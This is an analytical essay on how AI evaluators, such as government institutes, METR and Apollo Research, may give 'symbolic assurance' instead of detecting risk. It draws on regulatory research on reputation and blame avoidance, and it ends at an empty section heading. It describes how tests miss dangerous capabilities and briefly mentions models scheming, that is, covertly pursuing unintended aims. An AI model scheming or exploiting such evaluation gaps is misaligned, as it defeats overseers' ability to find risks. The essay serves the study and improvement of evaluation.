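# Symbolic assurance in AI evaluation: when government institutes and independent evaluators favour visible outputs over detecting risk

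## What is symbolic assurance, and who evaluates advanced AI?

Companies that build advanced AI models often let government bodies and independent research organisations test the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. The testers' reports reach ministers, journalists, customers and the developers themselves. The reports are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and research on public agencies gives some reason to worry about those tests, because bodies that depend on their reputation may come to prefer visible, easily defended work over work that finds serious problems.

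In a hypothetical case, an institute gets a new model two weeks before release. Its staff ask the model several hundred established questions about computer intrusion, compare its answers with those of human experts, and publish a careful, accurate report finding that the model performs below a skilled professional. A month later, somebody connects the model to software tools and leaves it running for two days, and it breaks into a company's network. The questions measured the model's knowledge, but the danger came from what it could do with tools and time, which nobody had tested.

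Symbolic assurance is evaluation work that signals safety or diligence without a matching ability to find serious risks or get them dealt with. Its opposite is a substantive finding, a specific, well-supported result about a real risk that could change what a developer or government does. We can't tell whether the invented institute gave symbolic assurance, because the story leaves out how much safety its report led people to believe in.

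### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than AI. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that modern organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper. The standard explanation was that such structures coordinate work efficiently, but Meyer and Rowan argued that they also bring legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the work improves. This incentive is strongest where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools, research units and government bureaucracies. Unlike manufacturers, schools are mostly not judged by customers on their output, so people rely on credentials and correct procedure.

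Correct procedure then conflicts with practical work. According to this theory, organisations cope by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between a formal activity and the practice or outcome it should affect. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Organisations also keep inspections few and ceremonial, because a thorough inspection can reveal things that damage their standing. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this.

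*Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) credits Bromley and Powell (2012) with distinguishing two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation announces a rule but does not follow it, while in means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose. The means–ends kind is probably the greater worry in AI testing. Somebody would notice if an institute promised tests before every release and then skipped them, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it ran the wrong tests, because they cannot see what the model would have done under the right ones.

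The best-known name for the ceremonial side of checking is "rituals of verification", from Power's *The Audit Society*. From the early 1980s, auditing in the United Kingdom and North America spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability, and argued that these demands fit poorly with what audits could deliver.

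Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes a similar gap in American employment. Employers responded to civil rights law with practices that appeared to forbid discrimination but did little to change it, and these practices came to shape what judges accepted as compliance. *Let's Talk* (2019), an article on financial regulation, takes from Edelman's book three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. AI testing meets at least the second condition, because there is no agreed list of the dangers in a given model to check an evaluator's work against.

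These writers had schools, auditors and employers in mind, and an AI evaluator differs from most of their cases because it is the inspector. The theory could apply to AI evaluation in two ways. A developer may prefer a ceremonial inspection to a thorough one. The evaluator, whose own output is hard to judge, may also avoid collecting figures on how often it misses things, much as the hospitals avoided cure rates. Both suggestions are inferences by analogy, so they are a reason to look for the pattern in AI testing but not evidence that it exists there.

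### Three forms of symbolic assurance

The gap between what an evaluation signals and its ability to detect risk can arise in the test itself, in what people do with the result, or in how they read the report.

A test may be incapable of finding the risk. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of roughly the first year of work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, staff reported that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another. A low score in one area therefore does not settle how much help the model could give in another. Staff also warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, because such tests do not mirror real use. An evaluator that ran only automated tests, in only one area, might have no chance of finding the problem, but it would still have a defensible output,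 meaning work that it can justify afterwards as a standard test correctly carried out.

A good test can also find a real danger that no one acts on. The developer may release the model unchanged, or an official may file the report and do nothing more. This need not be the evaluator's fault, but the arrangement as a whole is symbolic if a government or company points to the testing as a safeguard. Planning can prevent some of this. INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, recommends in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that evaluators settle beforehand who will use the results, for which decision, and which findings would lead that person to act differently. If no result would change anything, the test is hard to justify except as a display of diligence.

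Finally, readers may take a report to show more than it does. UK AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A company or a minister can still restate "the institute tested this model for three kinds of misuse" as "the government has checked this model", even against the evaluator's wishes. This resembles how the accrediting agencies and trustees that Meyer and Rowan describe accept credentials at face value.

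Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because they need different remedies. A more thorough test will not help if nobody acts on the findings, and testing the wrong thing cannot be fixed by wording the results carefully.

### Missed risks and false alarms

A missed risk, or false negative, is a real danger that an evaluation fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported danger that is not real. The detection rate is the share of real problems that an evaluator finds. If a model has ten dangerous abilities and the evaluator reports six, the detection rate is 60%. In practice nobody knows the total, so although readers can count the tests, pages and findings, they cannot work out a detection rate from them.

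How much a clean test result lowers the estimated risk depends heavily on the test's detection rate. Suppose that one in five models of some type has a particular dangerous ability and, for simplicity, that the tests never raise false alarms. If a test with a 90% detection rate comes back clean, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 20% to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). With a 20% detection rate, it falls only to about 16.7% (0.16 ÷ 0.96). An evaluator using either test could truthfully report finding no evidence of the ability.

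Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers rewrite prompts, train the model further on particular tasks, try to break its safeguards, or build software that lets it use files and the internet. UK AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated attacker would achieve. Testers may miss risks that appear only when an attacker gets more out of the model than they did. Elicitation can also produce false alarms. If testers tune a model on the tasks they later use to score it, the score comes out too high, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

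Short deadlines also cause evaluators to miss risks. UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, a standard tier with some manual work that takes one to two weeks, and a tier of several weeks that includes full red-teaming, in which specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards. Worrying results at one tier trigger the next. This saves a lot of effort, but if the quick tests miss a danger, the slower ones may never be run. Staff listed that possibility among their open scientific questions. Lowering the threshold for escalation would catch more of these cases, but it would also produce more false alarms and take up more weeks of expert time.

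### Fraud, capture and honest limits

Symbolic assurance differs from fraud because it does not require deceit, such as inventing results or hiding a danger that the evaluator has found. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent". They also declined to judge whether ceremonial organisations do harm on balance, since people who commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things function. Similarly, an AI testing institute whose early tests are weak may use its standing to hire good people and gain access to models, then run strong tests later.

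Capture means that an evaluator has come to serve the interests of those it examines. A captured evaluator would probably err in the developers' favour. Symbolic assurance can just as well suit a minister who wants something to announce, and it may even burden developers with long tests that find nothing. An evaluator can have both problems. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recorded critics' concern that the institutes' close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. This is a concern about capture, and it would remain even if every test were excellent.

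Symbolic assurance is harder to distinguish from the honest limits of measurement, because every test misses something and the science is young. The distinction depends on whether an evaluator signals more ability to detect risk than it has. When the British institute stated that its evaluations could not certify safety, it lowered the signal to match its ability, as an honest evaluator with imperfect instruments should. The case is less clear if the limitations appear deep in a technical annex and the press release omits them. As a rough check, if a serious miss would surprise the public but not the evaluator's own staff, the evaluator has probably signalled more ability than it has.

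### Who evaluates advanced AI

Other institutes copied the British one. Araujo and colleagues trace its origins to a taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023 and that became the AI Safety Institute that November. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. It tests models before and after release. According to its early account, the tests cover chemical and biological misuse, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous action, the strength of safeguards, and effects on individuals and society. Besides question sets and red-teaming, it uses agent tasks, in which a model must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. It publishes results, research, and Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations.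 The government funds it, with an initial commitment of about £100 million.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government also announced in November 2023. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, reported that in 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). During the second half of 2026 it became CAISSI. The official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses "SI", President Trump's preferred term for the technology, where earlier documents used "AI".

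NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government for testing. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with an emphasis on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it both examines American developers and defends their interests abroad.

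According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent head. The story also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on how safely certain systems performed no longer appeared. The centre still produces guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft for evaluating uplift. However, that guidance covers how to test, and only a report on what a test found can contain a substantive finding about a particular model.

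A network established in 2024 links institutes in ten jurisdictions: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time the network completed its first best-practice guide. UK AISI describes the guide as advice to third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, eliciting capabilities and keeping results comparable. The British institute, the American one and the network have all now dropped the word "safety" from their names, which reflects the politics of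 the subject but is very little evidence of how well anyone's tests work.

Outside government, METR, an American non-profit, has the longest public record. It studies mainly what models can do autonomously and the risk that developers lose control of them, and it publishes evaluation reports and reviews developers' own risk assessments. Evaluators differ in what money they will take from the companies they test. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Apollo Research, in London, tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Philanthropic grants paid for its early work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both included its results in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model.

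Access to unreleased models is mostly voluntary and sometimes disputed. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office was the exception among similar bodies, since it regulates the European market as well as evaluating models. The American centre still works through voluntary agreements. In 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Independent evaluators depend on permission at least as much. METR lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone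 can download and test without permission.

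## How does concern for reputation shape what an agency looks for?

Evaluators that can test models only with developers' permission depend on their reputation with those developers, but even agencies with strong legal powers depend on their reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, traced how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its influence over which medicines companies may sell. He argued that the agency's reputation was the main source of its power and also one of the ultimate limits on it.

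### Carpenter's theory

An agency's reputation is what its audiences believe about its abilities, conduct and distinct role. Its audiences are the groups whose judgement affects it, such as ministers, companies, scientists or the public. In Carpenter's theory, an agency gains most when people believe it can solve a problem, or offer a protection, that no other public body can. In *Taking Stock*, a review of research on how regulators manage their image, Maor stresses that these audiences have only a limited view of an agency's real performance. They are unsure how expert its staff are, and sometimes whether its actions are lawful.

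Carpenter divided reputation into four dimensions. Performance is whether the agency does its job competently and with enough vigour to make companies take notice. Moral conduct is whether it protects the people it serves and shows some compassion for those its decisions hurt. The procedural dimension is whether officials followed accepted rules in reaching decisions, and the technical dimension is whether they have the skills and methods the work demands. The same work can be good on one dimension and poor on another. For example, an inspector who follows every rule but uses an instrument that cannot detect the gas in question has a good procedural record and a poor technical one.

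A strong reputation brings an agency allies. If doctors, patients and journalists all trust a drug regulator, a politician who wants to overrule it has to argue with them too. Rimkutė (2022), in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*, lists legitimacy, authority and sometimes larger budgets among the rewards, and Carpenter treated building a reputation as equivalent to building a coalition. But Bertelli and Busuioc (2021) describe how an exceptionally strong reputation can constrain elected politicians, deflect oversight and, for a time, hide an agency's failures. People may then go on trusting an agency whose detection rate has fallen.

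Carpenter's advice for explaining a regulator's behaviour was to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". The most important audience may be the industry in one dispute and the scientific community in the next. Other theories of regulation concentrate on one outside influence, such as politicians trying to control officials (principal–agent theory) or industry winning them over (capture theory).

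### Why an agency cannot please everyone

Suppose a chemical plant has a small gas leak, which its safety equipment contains, and an inspector orders the plant to stop production. People living nearby may approve, but the company complains that the inspector skipped a step in the procedure, the mayor worries about jobs, and engineers elsewhere ask whether the leak was ever dangerous. If the inspector had let production continue, the neighbours would have complained and the others would have approved. Even a very skilled inspector could not have satisfied all of them, because they disagree about what the inspector's job is.

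Officials therefore have to choose which criticism to answer and what part of their reputation to defend. According to Rimkutė, they attend most to threats that strike where the agency is vulnerable. Research on a banking regulator fits this: the regulator tended to keep quiet about criticism in areas where its standing was secure and to reply where it was weaker. The choice can also change over time. Studies found that European Union agencies mostly presented themselves as technically skilled and effective, but gradually made more use of the other dimensions of their reputation.

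Concern for reputation could affect what an agency chooses to inspect, as well as what it defends in public communication. The theory gives reasons to expect that this concern could make an agency search either more or less.

### Rigour or avoidance

A reputation for technical skill gives officials a reason to look hard for problems. Their authority rests on the belief that they find what others miss, and that belief would suffer if somebody else uncovered a serious problem they had missed. They could also damage their reputation by bending to political pressure. Rimkutė cites a 2007 study by Krause and Corder of US government agencies' economic forecasts. Stable agencies that cared about their reputation for competence tended to resist political demands, while less stable ones were more likely to adjust their technical work to suit politicians. Reputation also affects how employees see themselves,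 and people who think of themselves as the country's best investigators may keep investigating when nobody is watching.

New information can damage an agency's good reputation. A thorough inspector may discover that a danger developed under the agency's own supervision, or that a site it praised last year is unsafe. Once officials know about the danger, they must act on it or explain why they did not, and either choice will annoy some audience. If nobody looks, officials may never face that choice. An agency can have excellent scientists and still steer them away from certain places, because the more admired it is, the more it has to lose from an awkward discovery.

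Concern for reputation should lead an agency to search more thoroughly for problems that others would notice than for problems only it could find. Suppose its officials care only about reputation and suspect a problem. The agency loses 2 units of standing if they look and find it, and 10 if they do not look and outsiders discover it. Looking then protects its reputation better only if outsiders have more than a one-in-five chance (2 ÷ 10) of discovering the problem by themselves. The harm the problem could do affects this calculation only through the scandal that would follow. These numbers are invented, and real officials also care about preventing harm.

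### Incidents at French industrial sites

*The Politics of Detection in Business Regulation* (Etienne, 2015) disputed the assumption in most enforcement research that regulators always want more and better information, and fall short only because they lack resources and know less than companies do. Its case study examined how French industrial-hazard regulators detect incidents, meaning small losses of control at high-hazard sites. Safety researchers value reports of small incidents because these incidents often share causes with rare disasters. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, for example, the site had eight similar incidents. Staff left three of them unreported and investigated only two.

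Etienne found that the French regulators, like the companies, interpreted the duty to report incidents narrowly. Employees at the sites could have told regulators about incidents that managers kept quiet, but the regulators had not asked them to, and received those who came forward anyway rather coolly. The regulators had mixed motives, but Etienne judged that the overarching one appeared to be concern about reputational risk, which made some types of incident and some ways of detecting them seem unimportant and others worth real effort. Drawing on this case and examples in other research, Etienne argued that regulators do not always want as much information as possible, and that reputation may shape which information they seek.

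On paper, the French duty to report was broad. In *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, an earlier study of a single chemical plant, Etienne (2010) explained that the courts required companies to report even events that had no consequences. Failure to report was a criminal offence with a minimum fine of €1,500, and the environment ministry told inspectors to refer every case to prosecutors.

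The plant in that earlier study had about 350 employees and a very good reputation with its inspectors, who praised its transparency. A device that controlled a chemical reaction failed twice, once because of a power cut and once because of a software fault, and each time the reaction ran out of control. Backup equipment worked and only a little gas escaped. If other safeguards had also failed, the plant could have released a large quantity of toxic gas. Managers recorded both events internally but did not report them to the inspectorate.

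The inspectors had ways of finding out that they did not use. Safety representatives at the plant regularly invited them to meetings about health and safety problems, but the inspectors did not attend. They could also have consulted the plant's internal register of incidents. After a third, nearly identical event, an operator went to the inspector directly. The plant's safety manager then explained why management had not reported the event, and the company avoided a penalty.

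The case gives only weak support to an explanation based on reputation, although it looks very much as if the officials would rather not have known. Etienne was studying the managers' motives, so the inspectors' reasons have to be inferred from their conduct. The same people had dealt with each other for six years, the safety manager found the inspector easy to talk to as a fellow engineer, and the inspectorate had let the plant exceed its limits on toxic air releases and issued only recommendations. Regulatory capture would explain all of this, but so would an honest belief that a company tells more to an inspector it trusts.

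The inspectorate did face reputational pressure. In 2001 an explosion at a chemical plant in Toulouse killed about 30 people, and public anger led the inspectorate to adopt a tougher policy and hire more staff. Inspectors also felt at greater risk of prosecution after an accident, since prosecutors had already brought two cases against colleagues. Inspectors at this plant still kept to their informal habits, although such pressure might be expected to make them look for small warnings and the ministry had repeatedly told them to be more distant.

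Visibility seems to have affected which incidents companies reported. In 2006 the French national database recorded 135 events in the chemical industry, and Etienne judged that outsiders would very likely have noticed 108 of them (80%), because of a fire, smoke, dead fish or something similar. Nobody knows how many invisible incidents went unrecorded, so the figure cannot give a reporting rate. It suggests, however, that regulators heard mainly about events that would have been hard to hide, and that the contained failures that could have served as warnings were more likely to go unreported.

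A third study, Etienne's *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation* (2015), shows that regulators did care about incident information in general. It draws on about 60 interviews with companies, trade associations and regulators in the French and British chemical and oil industries. Regulators and industry bodies in both countries had tried to get companies to share more about their incidents, partly through protected meetings, some of which regulators attended. These arrangements were fragile because companies feared that sharing would lead to enforcement or bad publicity, or help their competitors.

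The most likely way to reconcile the studies is that regulators wanted information in a form they could manage. In a protected meeting, the company chooses what to disclose and the public does not hear it. An employee's report may be harder to contain. Etienne (2015), in *Different ways of blowing the whistle*, distinguished "quiet" from "loud" reports by employees to British and French regulators, based on how widely the reports became known. When a report is loud, other people are watching the regulator before it has decided what to do. This would explain why officials were cool towards informants even if they did not dislike information as such, but it is an inference from the three studies together, and none of them tested it.

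### Threatened agencies and rigidity

Etienne's evidence comes from close study of a few places. Boon, Wynen and Verhoest (2023), in *Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?*, instead compared 34 American federal agencies between 1998 and 2010, using 332 yearly observations. They asked whether an agency becomes more flexible, in order to do better, or more rigid when its reputation is threatened.

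Psychologists who study organisations have long argued that managers under threat become rigid and turn to whatever they can still control. They centralise decisions, formalise procedures and press staff to conform. They also invite less information from below and rely on what they already believe. If this happened in an inspection agency, a junior tester who suspected that the standard test was missing something would struggle to be heard.

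Boon and colleagues measured reputation with a dataset that scores the tone of speeches in Congress about each agency. They defined two kinds of threat to reputation over three-year periods. A reputation was declining if its score was lower at the end of the period than at the start. Turbulence was how much the three yearly scores varied, measured by their standard deviation. An agency whose score rose sharply and fell back to where it began had a turbulent reputation but not a declining one. They measured rigidity with surveys of federal employees, which included questions about whether staff felt encouraged to find better ways of working and whether the agency rewarded creativity.

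Agencies were more rigid after their reputations had declined or been turbulent. Turbulence went with rigidity even when an agency's reputation was improving. The researchers suggest that an unstable reputation is stressful in itself, and that an excellent one is hard to maintain. Decline and turbulence did not strengthen each other's effects. These findings held in three statistical models that accounted for agencies' tendency to stay rigid from one year to the next.

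It is much less certain that the threats caused the rigidity. Boon and colleagues concede that the reverse is "equally plausible", since a rigid agency may serve people badly and earn a worse name. They ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one variable help to predict later values of another, and found that past reputation did help to predict rigidity (p = 0.029). But the test needed complete records, so it covered only 18 of the 34 agencies, and prediction does not establish causation. Their preferred model also treated the reputational threats as strictly exogenous, so it ruled out by assumption the possibility that rigidity affects later reputation, which they had conceded was plausible.

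The bigger limitation here is that the researchers used staff surveys, which measure how an agency feels to work in rather than how many problems it finds. Rigid procedures might even help some inspectors by making tedious checks harder to skip. They would mainly make it harder to find problems that no procedure covers. American agencies are also unusually visible and open to political control, as the researchers point out, so the link may be weaker elsewhere.

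### Objections to the theory

The obvious criticism of reputation theory is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. A researcher can say that an agency that searches hard for risks is protecting its technical reputation, and that one that looks away is protecting its record or its relations with industry. With four dimensions of reputation and half a dozen audiences to choose from, the researcher can nearly always find someone the agency's behaviour would have pleased. The term "reputational risk" then adds little to a description of what officials did. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised it as history but found it less useful on "what makes regulators tick".

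Rimkutė, who is sympathetic to the theory, accepts much of the basis for this complaint. Researchers still know little about which dimensions of reputation agencies put first, or the conditions under which they respond to one audience and ignore another. The theory cannot predict whether a given agency will look for risks or avoid looking until those conditions are specified.

Some scholars make the narrower criticism that the media's working habits, more than an agency's strategy, may determine which parts of its reputation the agency appears to stress. Maor replies that agencies communicate differently about different parts of their work, depending on how strong their reputation is in each and what critics allege. Journalists' habits alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The reply also partly answers the broader complaint, because a researcher can test it by first measuring the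 strength of a reputation and then checking whether the agency speaks or stays silent.

The other criticism is that strategic communication offers only short-term, symbolic solutions to a threat. Maor accepts that some of it is episodic, but argues that agencies also use it to build a reputation over many years, and that a strong public commitment can have lasting consequences, as with Mario Draghi's promise in 2012, as head of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. This is a fair reply as far as communication goes, but a central bank's promise can change how markets behave as soon as people believe it, while a hazard inspector's assurance does not repair a faulty valve.

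Motives are harder to establish. In that defence, Maor concedes that agencies set priorities among the dimensions of their reputation "whether intentionally or not". If these priorities need not be intentional, the evidence shows a pattern in what agencies do, but not why they do it. An agency may keep silent to protect itself or because a minister has told it to, and Maor warns researchers to check for such pressure.

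Asking officials about their motives does not settle the matter either. At the French chemical plant, the safety manager said the first two events went unreported because an inspector had stopped production at a sister plant after managers there reported an incident. Etienne checked the dates and found that the sister plant's trouble came later, so it could not have been the reason. The manager may not have been lying, since people often supply a sensible reason for something they did without much thought. There is no reason to think regulators remember their motives any better than the people they regulate.

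Researchers could learn more by fixing their predictions before they look at the behaviour. They would first record which audience an agency depends on and what it would lose if it found a problem. They would then compare how hard its inspectors search for problems that outsiders would notice with how hard they search for equally serious ones that outsiders would not. A consistent gap would be hard to attribute to a shortage of money or skill, provided that both kinds of problem were about equally hard to find. The research that Maor reviews is mostly about communication, and Maor lists the relationship between regulators' public statements and what they do as a question for future work.

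## When does fear of blame favour a defensible test over a searching one?

Predictions of that kind depend on what officials expect to lose, which is the subject of research on blame avoidance. Blame avoidance means choosing actions, procedures or wording to reduce the chance of being held responsible for a bad outcome. An evaluator with two weeks to examine an AI model can run a standard test and produce a report it can defend whatever happens later. It could instead search for a danger that no standard test covers, but it might find nothing, or end up with a finding that others dispute.

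### Blame and credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to voters' "negativity bias", a tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others or join whichever side is winning. They will even give up the freedom to decide for themselves when using it could have brought them a lot of credit, because they can then say that the rules left them no choice.

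Most officials never face voters, but they may still fear blame because politicians pass the pressure on to them. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, the researchers Nielsen and Moynihan found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance. Managers in that position have more to lose from bad figures than to gain from good ones.

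Weaver's claim is probably too strong as a general law. In research on welfare reform, governments lost support when they cut benefits but gained about as much when they expanded them. According to *On credit and blame*, a research note in *Policy Sciences*, analysts often invoke credit-seeking and blame avoidance, although neither is well understood. It is safer to assume that the balance between the two differs from one job to another, and to examine it for evaluators specifically.

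### Presentation, delegation and procedure

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sorts the ways officeholders avoid blame into three groups. The AI evaluation examples below are invented.

- **Presentational strategies** try to change what people think of an event, through excuses, justifications or spin. After a missed risk, an institute might point out that its report covered only three kinds of misuse.
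- **Agency strategies** limit formal responsibility, usually by delegating. The institute might hire a contractor to run its biology tests, so that the contractor has to answer for them.
- **Policy strategies** use procedures that remove discretion or attract the least criticism. The institute might give every model the same published set of questions, so that no member of staff ever has to decide what to look for.

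Each of these choices can have a good reason. A contractor may know more biology, and a fixed set of questions makes models comparable. An outsider who sees only the choice cannot tell whether an institute made it to avoid blame.

Delegation and procedure protect people from blame only if they are in place before something goes wrong. Once the newspapers have the story, officeholders mostly have to rely on presentation, and Hood and colleagues found that it often did not help. They studied two failures of school-leaving examinations. In Scotland in 2000, about 16,700 candidates had missing or incorrect results. In England in 2002, examination boards had moved grade boundaries further than officials recommended, and 1,945 candidates eventually received better overall grades. The researchers scored the blame in about 100 days of stories from six newspapers, then estimated whether a minister's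 response on one day changed the level of blame on the next.

None of the eleven Scottish responses had a detectable effect. Seven of the twelve English ones did. Blame grew after two of these, both rebuttals, and eased after the other five, four of which included an apology or some practical remedy. The English education minister's resignation made no detectable difference to the next day's coverage.

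Delegation did not protect ministers much either. Both countries had separate examination bodies, but journalists still pursued the ministers. The English minister dismissed the head of the examinations regulator, who denied responsibility and publicly attacked the minister.

If excuses and delegation work this badly, a cautious official has more reason to rely on procedure. But Hood and colleagues did not test whether procedure works any better, and two British examination scandals are narrow evidence for a general rule. Excuses may also last longer in AI evaluation. Elston et al. (2025) explain that, in current theory, officials can deny a problem only while the denial is plausible and their past denials do not count against them. A student can see that a grade is missing, but specialists may argue for months over whether a model had a dangerous ability when the institute tested it.

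### Risks to society and risks to the institution

Blame did not match the amount of harm in the examination cases. Far more candidates were affected in Scotland, but the political consequences were if anything greater in England, where the minister resigned. Officials who want to protect themselves from blame therefore have to consider something other than the amount of harm.

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonisation*, distinguished two kinds of risk an official might watch: societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, and institutional risks, which threaten the organisation managing societal risks or the legitimacy of its rules and methods. An organisation that takes responsibility for a societal risk also takes on an institutional one, because it may fail. Its officials then add rules and assessments to control the chance of failure, but each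 addition is something else they can fail at. Rothstein and colleagues called this "risk colonisation" because the language and methods of risk spread through more and more of the organisation's work.

In AI evaluation, the societal risk might be that a model helps somebody make a dangerous virus. The institutional risk is a newspaper report that an institute tested the model and found nothing. A better biology test reduces both risks, while a paragraph of disclaimers reduces only the institutional one. A true finding that the developer angrily disputes may reduce the societal risk but leave the institute worse off, at least for a while. An evaluator that attends mainly to institutional risk will therefore do good work only when reducing that risk also reduces the societal one.

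Power, whose book on auditing described "rituals of verification", argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that professionals who must increasingly account for their decisions become preoccupied with secondary risks, meaning risks to their own reputation and legal position. They keep records with a later inquiry in mind, qualify their opinions and add small print. A doctor may order a scan mainly to have it on file. Power saw a danger that experts would stop offering the judgement people consult them for.

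Extensive documentation is not always defensive. Testers who record their prompts, tools and settings well enough for someone else to repeat the test make it easier to trace a missed risk back to them, whereas a record that they completed each step proves little more than diligence. Making records public does not ensure that an organisation will keep the more detailed kind, since officials can respond to openness by changing what they write down. *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* (Hood, 2007) examined this conflict between demands for transparency and the wish to escape blame.

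### Leaver's "minimal squawk" model

So far, blame has been treated as something that simply follows a failure. In the economic model in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007, later published in the American Economic Review), someone with an interest in the decision chooses when to complain. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from the economist Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators pacify companies in the hope of a job with them. Leaver noted that legislation had largely prevented such moves, and asked whether a wider concern for professional reputation could have a similar effect on honest, public-spirited regulators.

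The example is an American public utility commission, a state board that controls what electricity companies may charge. At a rate review, the commission works out how much revenue a company needs to cover its costs and earn a fair return. If costs have fallen since the last review, the commission can be tough and open a new one to bring prices down, or be generous and do nothing. Being tough is right when costs are low, but when they are high the commission should do nothing, because a review is expensive and would achieve nothing useful.

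Only the company knows its true costs for certain. The regulator gets an imperfect reading of them, and able regulators get more accurate readings than less able ones. Regulators know how able they are, but nobody else does. They care about making the right decision, and also about what their professional peers and possible future employers think of their ability. Events then happen in this order:

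1. The company announces when it will complain. Its best policy turns out to be to publicise tough decisions that were mistaken and keep quiet about generous ones.
2. The regulator gets a reading of the company's costs and decides whether to be tough or generous.
3. The company complains or stays silent, as it said it would.
4. Peers see the decision and any complaint, and revise their opinion of the regulator.

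An example with invented numbers shows where the bias comes from. Suppose half of all regulators are able and read costs correctly 90% of the time, the other half do so 60% of the time, and all of them act on their reading. Peers then put the chance that a regulator is able at 60% if a tough decision proves right (0.9 ÷ 1.5) and at 20% if it proves wrong (0.1 ÷ 0.5). They learn nothing from a generous decision, so their estimate stays at 50%.

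An able regulator who judges costs to be low and acts tough can expect an average opinion of 56% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%), compared with 50% for doing nothing. A less able regulator in the same position can expect only 44%, so doing nothing protects their reputation better.

Less able regulators will give in to this only if reputation matters enough to them. In Leaver's notation, W is the satisfaction a regulator gets from a right decision, and δ is the weight the regulator puts on peers' opinion. With the numbers above, doing nothing becomes tempting once δ exceeds about 3.3 times W. Below that level, all regulators act on their readings.

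Even above it, less able regulators cannot always do nothing. If they did, peers would conclude that any tough regulator was able, so a less able one could gain by being tough. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone, able regulators always act on a low-cost reading and less able ones do so only sometimes. Regulators as a group end up too generous, even without bribery.

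The bias depends on the company complaining selectively. If it publicised the truth after every decision, a less able regulator could not hide its mistakes. If it never said anything, peers would learn too little for reputation to favour either choice. In both cases, regulators would act on their readings. A critic who publicised only mistakenly generous decisions would push less able regulators into being too tough.

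AI testing resembles this in some ways. A developer usually knows more about its model than an outside tester does, and has more reason to protest a false alarm than to reveal that the tester missed something. If the analogy holds, the evaluators who are least sure of their methods will be the most reluctant to report a danger. The analogy is weaker where outside researchers can test a released model, because they can publicise misses that the developer would keep quiet about.

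### Evidence from American electricity regulators

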